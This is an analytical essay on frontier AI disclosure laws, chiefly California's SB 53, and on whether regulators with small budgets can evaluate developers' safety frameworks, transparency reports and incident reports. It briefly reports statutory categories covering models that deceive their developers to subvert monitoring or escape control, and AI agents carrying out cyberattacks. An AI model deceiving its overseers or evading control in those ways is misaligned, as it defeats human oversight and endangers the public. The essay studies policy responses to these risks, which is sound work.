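# Does mandated AI safety disclosure work when regulators cannot evaluate what is disclosed?

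## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and to whom?

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that train the largest AI models to document how they guard against catastrophe and to notify officials when something goes badly wrong. "Frontier" means the most advanced models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In September 2025, California enacted the first American law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York and Illinois have followed, and the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties on companies that offer such models there.

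SB 53 requires developers to publish a description of the safeguards they have chosen and then to follow it. It does not license models or set a maximum level of risk. The law therefore depends on whether the people who read these disclosures can evaluate them. If a developer reports that its new model gave people only modest help with a dangerous biology task, someone has to judge whether the test was hard enough to support that conclusion, and much of the expertise needed is inside the companies. If the officials who receive the report cannot judge it, it is not obvious what the law still achieves.

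### How California arrived at disclosure

California's legislators first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, also by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the earlier bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and the Attorney General could have demanded unredacted copies of their records. Fines would have run up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offenses.

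Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and that it rested on too little evidence about how AI systems were developing. He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report cited tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about smoking and cancer as a reason for making companies' internal risk findings public early. It also recommended an incident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

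The California Report also introduced the phrase "trust but verify" to this debate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the idea as a division of labor. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they have the technical knowledge, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The disclosures are also meant to give lawmakers better evidence for future rules.

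Legislators weakened SB 53's verification provisions before the bill reached the governor. As the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations recorded in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July 2025 draft would have required annual independent audits, starting in 2030, of whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. Legislators deleted that requirement in September. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to update by regulation the definition of who the law covers. The remaining verification measures were mostly incident reports, whistleblower protections and the Attorney General's right to sue.

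### Which companies and which dangers

The details below come from the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI laws. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's obligations fall on large developers. When the law passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported estimates that only a few models had crossed the computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon.

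Everything else turns on the term "catastrophic risk". The statute defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The harm must also come about in one of the ways on a closed list. The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user. Scale and route both have to be present. (The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if either would do, which makes the law look broader than it is.)

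The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm that builds up over many separate incidents, however large the total, so ten thousand small frauds committed with a model's help would not qualify.

### What SB 53 requires

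The central document is the safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It is a developer's standing account of how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, and the review of both before release or extensive internal use. The ten also include the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it.

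The phrase "describes how" requires little detail. A developer has to say how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the statute doesn't specify how much access they get or how often they do assessments. The stricter requirement is to "comply with" what the developer has written. As Singer and Phillips-Robins noted, the law prescribes no particular standards or methods, but a company must follow its own once it has written them. A precise promise therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one.

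Developers must review their framework at least once a year and may change the commitments in it. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing, and a weaker rule can be in force for up to a month before outsiders read about it.

Every frontier developer must publish a separate transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact the company, the release date, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under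 their framework. A system card, the long document on capabilities, tests and safeguards that many developers already publish with a model, satisfies the duty if it contains this information. Because the law requires only summaries of the assessments and results, it gives readers no right to the underlying test data.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request that text directly, but SB 53 does not, so the state must rely on its ordinary tools of investigation and litigation.

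A third duty partly fills a gap in the transparency report. "Deploy" means making a model available to third parties, so a model that a company uses only in-house triggers no report. Some of the more worrying risks would first appear during in-house use. Large developers must therefore send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set "another reasonable schedule" by writing to OES. The July 2025 draft would have made these assessments public. The final law makes them confidential and exempt from public records requests, so OES is the only outside body certain to see them.

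Incident reporting is the fourth duty, and it applies to all frontier developers. The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialized.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
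- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty to tell OES. Only the deception category can cover a near miss, and the developer itself decides whether the episode "materially" raised the risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins called this a high bar, well above the one in earlier drafts of the bill, and warned that less information sharing might make it harder for governments to deal with later harms.

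A developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or a public safety agency rather than OES. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

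The statute also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and prohibits large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a published evaluation turns out to be wrong, the state therefore has to show more than the error to win a case against the developer.

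The other provision protects insiders. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The July draft also covered contractors, but the final law does not. The protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without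 the report. For a state with few experts, this may be the most useful part of the statute, because the person making the complaint already understands the material.

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. They apply to missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and only from large developers. A frontier developer with revenue under $500 million must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the statute for failing to do so.

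### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also shrank before it was final. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 would have banned the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. When she signed it in December 2025, her office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives the effective date as January 1, 2027.

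Illinois became the first state to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models with its AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315), according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026).

In the EU, developers disclose mainly to the regulator. The AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter sends its full framework, and a report on each model, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer publishes summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code also requires signatories to report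 the theft of model weights within five days, even if no one was hurt.

| Rules | Published | Sent to officials | Enforcer and largest penalty | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; justification of material changes; transparency report for each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports (15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger) | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
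| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; transparency report | Incident reports (72 hours) | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and model reports on a pattern similar to California's | Incident reports | Not confirmed | Enacted by August 2026; start date not confirmed |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | Full framework; report on each model; serious incident reports (2 to 15 days, by type of harm) | European Commission, through the AI Office; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |

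Federal law could still displace the American requirements in the table. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. OES may let developers satisfy the incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one appears. The Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law* reported in late 2025 that House leaders had proposed adding a freeze on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and that a draft executive order would set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws. President Trump signed an order creating such a task force that December. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though, and in November 2026 the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others still discussed how California should implement SB 53. The federal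 government had not yet settled its own approach.

### The officials on the receiving end

The claim that regulators cannot evaluate these disclosures needs checking against the agencies concerned. For California, the state's budget papers allow a fairly precise answer, but they record what the Governor proposed in early 2026, and the enacted amounts may differ.

OES is a large agency, but it handles earthquakes, wildfires and emergency calls. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) puts the agency's proposed 2026–27 budget at $3 billion, with 1,914 positions. For SB 53, the Governor requested two positions and $618,000 a year to build and run two intake channels, one for incident reports and one for confidential summaries of internal risk. That is slightly less than the three positions and $668,000 the agenda lists for a law on evacuating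 household pets in emergencies.

Until the last weeks of the session, the bill required incident reports to go to the Attorney General, and the cost estimate that legislators saw in August 2025 was based on that plan. The September amendments sent the reports to OES instead. The Administration later told the Senate committee that the bill's fiscal analysis had left out OES's costs because those amendments came so late. Legislators therefore chose OES to receive the most sensitive disclosures without an estimate of what it would cost OES to read them.

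OES staff outside the two new posts could also help. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page shows that the agency runs its reporting portal through this center, which the California Governor's Office (2026) describes as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. People there should be able to understand a report about an AI-driven intrusion. They are less likely to have expertise in biological weapons or models that deceive their developers, and the budget request mentions no specialists in either. OES has gained at least one person with a background in frontier AI policy, Michael Chen, an author of the Carnegie report who has since moved there from Oxford. Two others who worked on that report have joined AI developers, Cuéllar at Anthropic and the adviser Dean Ball at OpenAI, which suggests that OES faces competition for such people.

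OES has limited powers as well as a small staff. It must review the incident reports that developers file, and from 2027 it must produce an anonymized annual summary. It may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not let it demand further documents, test a model, or order a developer to change a safeguard or delay a release. An OES analyst who thought a risk summary was wrong could do little more than write back to the developer or alert another agency.

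The Attorney General's office is better placed, though its strength is in law. The California Assembly Budget Committee (2026) lists a request for eight permanent positions and about $2.2 million a year to cover whistleblower complaints, an annual report to the Legislature and all enforcement. In the August 2025 estimate, also for eight positions, the Department of Justice described them as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in its Consumer Protection Section. The department expects to need outside consultants with "deep technical expertise" and budgets $250,000 for them. The assumed rate for computer science experts in the committee's agenda, given for a different law on social media warning labels, is $500 to $1,000 an hour or more. At those rates, $250,000 buys 250 to 500 hours, enough for one expert to study a single dispute closely but far too few to read every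 system card as it comes out.

AB 853, a related law, requires labels on AI-generated media. The department told legislators that it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate these disclosures at the scale required. Labels are a different kind of disclosure, and arguably an easier one to check.

A third body, the California Department of Technology, must advise the Legislature each year on whether the law's definitions still cover the right companies. Its first report is due on January 1, 2027. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026) recorded in an April agenda a request for one information technology manager and $360,000 in one-time money for temporary help and consultants. The Administration says the work includes technical assessments of the risks that frontier models pose to the state and continuous consultation with researchers, industry and civil society.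 The manager would also be the main liaison with OES and the Attorney General.

The three requests total 11 positions and about $3.2 million in the first year, excluding the technology manager's salary. None of the agendas describes a post for someone who would design or rerun a safety evaluation. So the premise that regulators cannot evaluate what is disclosed largely holds for California, although the state can hire an expert when a particular case is worth the money. This limitation reflects the law's design as much as its budget. Legislators gave OES the job of reviewing reports and the Attorney General the job of prosecuting violations, but they did not ask either to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

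We found no budget or headcount figures for the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services or for the staff who review safety disclosures at the EU AI Office. On paper, the EU AI Office has the powers that California's agencies lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

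## How could disclosure work if the regulator cannot judge its content?

Evaluating a safety disclosure can mean any of four checks. A form check determines whether a required document exists and covers the required headings. A consistency check determines whether a developer did what its document says it will do. A truth check determines whether the stated facts and test results are correct, and an adequacy check determines whether the measures described are enough for the risk. These checks require different knowledge, so a regulator that is very bad at one may be good at another.

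### Four checks on one promise

A promise in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, shows the differences. Under the April 2025 version, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, make a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. These can include training the model to refuse such help, screening conversations with software, and banning users who keep seeking it.

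Checking the form of this promise is easy. OpenAI's text includes the threshold and safeguards that SB 53 requires, and a legal assistant could confirm both against the statute in an afternoon. The only hard part is deciding when a paragraph is too general to describe anything.

Suppose OpenAI releases a model and labels it High. For the consistency check, an investigator would determine whether staff wrote the internal reports on capabilities and safeguards that the framework calls for, whether the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed them, and whether the safeguards were running on the day of release. This requires dated records, the power to demand them, and perhaps an employee who will explain who signed what. The work requires no knowledge of biology and is close to what a consumer protection lawyer ordinarily does.

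But this work stays ordinary only if the model's rating is correct. If OpenAI rates the model below High, the promise doesn't apply, so the investigator must check the rating before deciding whether the company broke the promise. The word "sufficiently" creates a similar problem when the promise does apply, because the investigator must judge whether the company did enough to keep it. A consistency check is enough when a promise names a date, a number, or a person who must sign, but the two harder checks are also needed when it depends on a test result and a word of judgment.

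The truth check concerns the tests behind the label. A developer might quiz the model on handling pathogens, or compare novices who use it with novices who have only the internet. To verify the reported result, a checker needs the model itself (including a version that does not refuse), the questions, the scoring method, and enough skill in biology and machine learning to notice weak testing. Testers who give a model poor instructions or no software tools will underestimate its abilities, so a system card can report every score accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. Few people outside the companies could catch this. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the labs that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

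Suppose the label is right and the screening software blocks 98 of every 100 dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through and nobody bans the account, a user who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An adequacy check therefore has to account for how many people would try, how soon the company would notice them, and how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting an answer. Someone must then decide how much of the remaining risk the public should bear, and a biologist has no special authority on that question.

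*Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government set "binding adequacy standards on a fixed cycle" and treats checking companies' claims as a separate function. SB 53 contains no such standard. Even an expert who found OpenAI's safeguards too weak would have nothing in the statute to measure them against, so hiring more experts would not by itself let California judge whether safeguards are adequate.

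### Who has to understand the document?

Disclosure could change what developers do by several routes, and some of them need hardly any understanding on the state's part.

The least demanding mechanism is planning. A company that must publish a framework has to put someone in charge of it, choose thresholds and get senior managers to agree to them. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that requiring firms to plan suits industries where firms differ widely and the government finds it hard to measure results. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Only the people who write and carry out the plan need to understand it. The state needs a form check to confirm that the plan exists and an occasional consistency check to make sure the company uses it.

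Planning rules help least where a developer already had a plan. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do, and that Anthropic endorsed the bill partly for that reason. The rules probably do more where a large developer has no serious framework or would otherwise let its framework lapse when competition intensifies, but they don't fix a bad plan made in good faith.

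Published promises can also become legally enforceable. Enforcing them takes lawyers and judges, who mainly check whether a company's conduct is consistent with what it promised. SB 53 makes this possible directly by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Consumer law can do something similar, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* applies this point to the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies promised to maintain "robust internal controls", give an internal team the power to carry them out, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the work. A lawyer can check whether the team, the auditor and the committee exist, but deciding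 whether the controls are "robust" requires judging their adequacy, which the accord leaves to an auditor the company chooses.

Enforcement also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise language before anyone can rely on it. A false statement case still requires someone to check whether the disputed statement is true, but they don't have to check the rest of the disclosure, and the check is only needed when a case is worth the cost of an expert.

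Disclosure that works through markets requires much more of its readers. Customers can reward the safer of two developers only if they know which one is safer, which requires truth and adequacy checks, done by the customers themselves or by an intermediary. Even customers who fully understood the disclosures might not care about the risks. A bank that buys a coding model, for example, has little reason to pay more for a developer that lowers the risk of a biological attack, because almost all of the risk the model adds falls on strangers.

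Investors have more reason to read closely, since a disaster could ruin the company they own. Almost a third of the filing for Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. But investors can lose only what they put in. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that limited liability makes sense when insurance, bonds or compensation funds can pay for the harm afterwards, but that none of them can pay for a catastrophe. It also cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Shareholders who fully understood the risk section might still press the company not to pause.

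Unlike the other audiences, safety researchers inside the company can judge whether a test was serious and whether a safeguard works. They can hold their managers to the published framework, and they can object, resign, or use the whistleblower channel. Staff can cover all four checks without any expertise in government, but this depends on a few people being willing to risk their careers, which is easier for those without shares or a visa at stake.

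Last, lawmakers may learn from what companies disclose and write better rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins described SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", and *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals on advanced AI, recommends reporting rules partly because they let governments develop expertise in collecting and analyzing such information. Legislative staff and their advisers have to understand the material, but they don't have to do so on release day. They can also learn from many imperfect reports, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction. If every developer tests its models too gently, for example, lawmakers will wrongly conclude that the models are safe. Checking a sample of the reports for accuracy is therefore valuable.

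California has moved toward stronger rules, but it is hard to attribute this to SB 53's disclosures. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended state safety standards, licensed auditors and the power to shut down dangerous systems. It also proposed cutting the deadline for critical incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that he convened the panel after high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents. Lawmakers would have learned of those attacks from the news even without SB 53. The proposal to make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development looks more like the intended process, in which officials discover what they don't know and ask for it.

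### Why silence should give a weak developer away

According to an old argument in economics, good firms will disclose without any law, and bad firms will then have to follow. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Economists call the result "unravelling".

Suppose three developers have safety scores of 30, 60 and 90 out of 100. Each developer knows its own score. Customers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they value a developer more the safer they believe it is. A developer may publish its score or stay silent, but cannot publish a false one.

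If all three developers stay silent, customers treat each as average and value it at 60. The developer at 90 does better by publishing, so it publishes. Customers can now work out that the two silent developers are at 30 and 60, and they value each at 45. The developer at 60 therefore publishes too. The last developer gains nothing by staying silent, because everyone knows that its score is 30.

This depends on the ban on false scores. Grossman and Milgrom in effect assumed that somebody checks whether the scores are true. If nobody can, the developer at 30 can claim 90 as well. All three will then claim 90, the claims will carry no information, and customers will go back to valuing each at 60, which is 30 points too high for the worst developer and 30 too low for the best. Customers will also pay the best developer nothing for whatever it spent to reach 90, which gives it a reason to spend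 less next time.

SB 53 partly meets that assumption by banning materially false statements. The ban should work fairly well for plain facts, such as whether an outside evaluator tested the model before release. It works less well for a conclusion such as "this model gives novices little help", which a company can reach in good faith from a weak test.

Unravelling can also stop when publishing harms the developer, by giving away trade secrets or raising the risk of lawsuits. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing 20 points. The developer at 90 still publishes, since it keeps 70. The developer at 60 would keep only 40, which is less than the 45 it gets if it and the developer at 30 both stay silent. Those two therefore stay silent, and customers cannot tell them apart. Robert Verrecchia worked out the general case in 1983.

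Ronald Dye added another exception in 1985. If readers are unsure whether a company has the information, its silence may be innocent. This matters for AI because developers decide which tests to run. A developer that never runs a demanding test for biological misuse has no bad result to withhold, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from one that ran the test and withheld a bad result.

Even when claims are truthful and disclosure has no costs, it works only if customers distrust silence. Suppose half of customers still value a silent developer at 60, while the other half correctly infer 30. The developer at 30 would then be valued at 45 on average if it stayed silent and at 30 if it disclosed, so it will stay silent.

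Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested voluntary disclosure in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another, but could not lie about it. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more when the guess was high. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. The players who withheld numbers had judged fairly accurately how guessers would respond. Guessers grew more skeptical when they learned the true number after each round.

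Readers of AI disclosures rarely get such feedback. Catastrophes should be rare, and a year without one could mean that safeguards were good, or that they were bad and the developer was lucky. The players also saw only a single number, in a game with small stakes. A professional analyst might be warier, so the experiment is better evidence of how the general public would read a disclosure than of how the Attorney General would.

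A mandate like SB 53 forbids silence by requiring a description, but a developer can still fill every heading with boilerplate that rules nothing out. Checking that each heading is filled won't catch this, so the reader must distrust vagueness the way the customer in the unravelling story distrusts silence.

A second experiment by the same three researchers, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), comes closer to this situation. The player with the secret number had to report it truthfully, but could give it plainly or as a string of numbers that the reader had to add up. Players chose complicated reports more than half the time. This benefited them because readers made systematic mistakes, apparently because they were overconfident in their arithmetic or didn't ask why anyone would present a good number so awkwardly. A truthful system card of several hundred pages could have the same effect.

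### From reading to changed behavior

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe an "action cycle" that begins when a company discloses information. Users notice the information, understand it and make different choices because of it. The company then notices those choices, works out what caused them and changes its practices. If any step fails, the disclosure has no effect through this route. Fung, Graham and Weil found that policies succeed when the information becomes "embedded" in routines people already follow, as when diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window while deciding where to eat.

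For the cycle to work on OpenAI's biology promise, a corporate customer would have to open the company's system card, find the biology section, compare it with a rival's section based on different tests, and choose a supplier partly on that basis. OpenAI would then have to realize that it had lost the contract over biological risk rather than price. Each step is possible, but all of them together look unlikely. The cycle would be more plausible if large buyers wrote safety questions into their standard contracts. Brookings expects something similar, with transparency reports and risk assessments becoming normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. A purchasing department could then run a form check without specialist knowledge, although it would mostly learn which suppliers had the paperwork.

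Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a more basic objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that seeing inside a system does not necessarily give people knowledge of it or power over it, although the case for transparency assumes that it does. Observers may lack the training to interpret what they see, and a company can bury what matters in a mass of accurate detail. The system may change after it is inspected, and even someone who understands it perfectly may be unable to make anyone act. They also stress that an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions around the code, so looking inside a model would not be enough to hold the system to account.

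Much of this fits frontier AI closely, because developers themselves do not fully understand why their models behave as they do. It most weakens the hope that the public will read system cards and discipline companies. It matters less for planning and for suits over broken promises, which could work even if no outsider ever understood the model. In planning, the company is its own reader, and in a suit, a court needs to know only whether the company did what it said.

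### Should transparency come first?

Supporters of SB 53's approach do not usually claim that disclosure is enough. In a November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and others describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure lets governments act now while they gather evidence for later rules. Ziosi and others call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that California must still strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

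Two essays published on Stanford Law School's website in January 2026 make the opposing case. *California’s Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 requires companies to say what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment, and it does not stop a company from releasing a model that fails its own tests. The essay argues that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created an appearance of oversight, and adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. The companion piece, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

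The essays back this up with scores, which deserve little weight. The first gives SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles from a list of 37. The second uses a different scale and ten principles, and marks the law down for omissions such as intellectual property rights in training data, which have little to do with mass casualties. The list of past failures is also weak evidence, because a crash that happened despite disclosure rules does not show how many crashes the rules prevented.

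"Disclosure of intentions" is also not quite accurate, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, and a court can enforce that duty. The first essay leaves this duty out of its three principal obligations. If OpenAI's framework bars the release of a model rated High without safeguards, releasing one anyway would violate SB 53. A narrower form of the objection still holds, because the company writes the standard, runs the test that triggers it, and may later weaken it by publishing a justification.

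Before SB 53 became law, California's own advisers wrote in the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary (quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). A critic can therefore accept "trust but verify" and still argue that SB 53 relies mostly on trusting developers, with little verification.

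The best reply for the transparency side is that stricter rules need expertise even more. If officials cannot judge a system card, giving them the power to approve a model's release will not enable them to judge the model. Dean Ball made this argument in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional about the federal government's sudden move to restrict new models. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval, and that every request would be refused until some standard existed. Ball currently works for OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the question, though he said he was not speaking for the company. He also argued against licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, an April 2026 article, because he doubted that one licensing body could cover every risk of a general-purpose technology.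 He favored private bodies that verify safety claims.

The federal episode supports part of his case. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models and a review process with no published criteria, which the White House said it would keep secret. Federal officials had the access and leverage that California's agencies lack, but outsiders could not run even a form check on how the officials used them. Even with expert review, disclosure is still needed so that someone can check the reviewers.

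Still, one badly run process is weak evidence that a government could never run one well. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, examine the same improvised restrictions and conclude that Congress should address the missing expertise by creating a new expert agency to enforce testing and transparency rules. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since the Carnegie report also wants a stronger verification system. They differ over what should happen to the models that companies release while the government is still learning.

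If the regulator cannot judge what is disclosed, whether disclosure works depends on warnings coming before the worst harm. In cybersecurity they seem to have come in time. AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies in 2026, and within months California had proposals for tougher rules. In biology they may not, because the first clear sign that a model can help a novice make a weapon could be an attack that kills more than 50 people, the threshold in the statute's definition.

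## What have consumer and environmental disclosure rules achieved?

Lenders in the United States must state their interest rates in a standard form, surgeons must describe the risks of an operation, and factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. Legislatures have used such rules for decades, mostly where the reader knows much less than the company, so researchers have had time to measure their effects. Nobody can yet do that for SB 53. Rules that give consumers complicated documents have mostly failed. Rules that make a simple result public, or that make a company examine its own operations, seem to have done better, although the evidence for some famous successes is weaker than their reputation suggests.

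### The case that disclosure cannot work

The best-known critics of mandated disclosure are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone and surveyed the research on whether such laws help anyone. They expanded the article into a book in 2014. In a summary of the book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

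They criticize rules that make one party give another a standard set of facts to help the second choose wisely, but they do not claim that information is useless. They argue that such a rule works only if lawmakers, companies and readers all do their parts, and that each part is hard.

Lawmakers must identify a real problem, decide that disclosure suits it, choose the right facts and describe them clearly, but their incentives push them to require too much disclosure. Vivid cases of one person's misfortune, or "trouble stories", create pressure to act, and disclosure costs the government almost nothing and offends few people. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 to 0. When the trouble recurs, lawmakers add to the disclosure and rarely remove anything.

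Companies must work out what a vague disclosure rule covers, collect the facts and present them usefully. A company that fears enforcement will include too much, which makes the disclosure harder to use.

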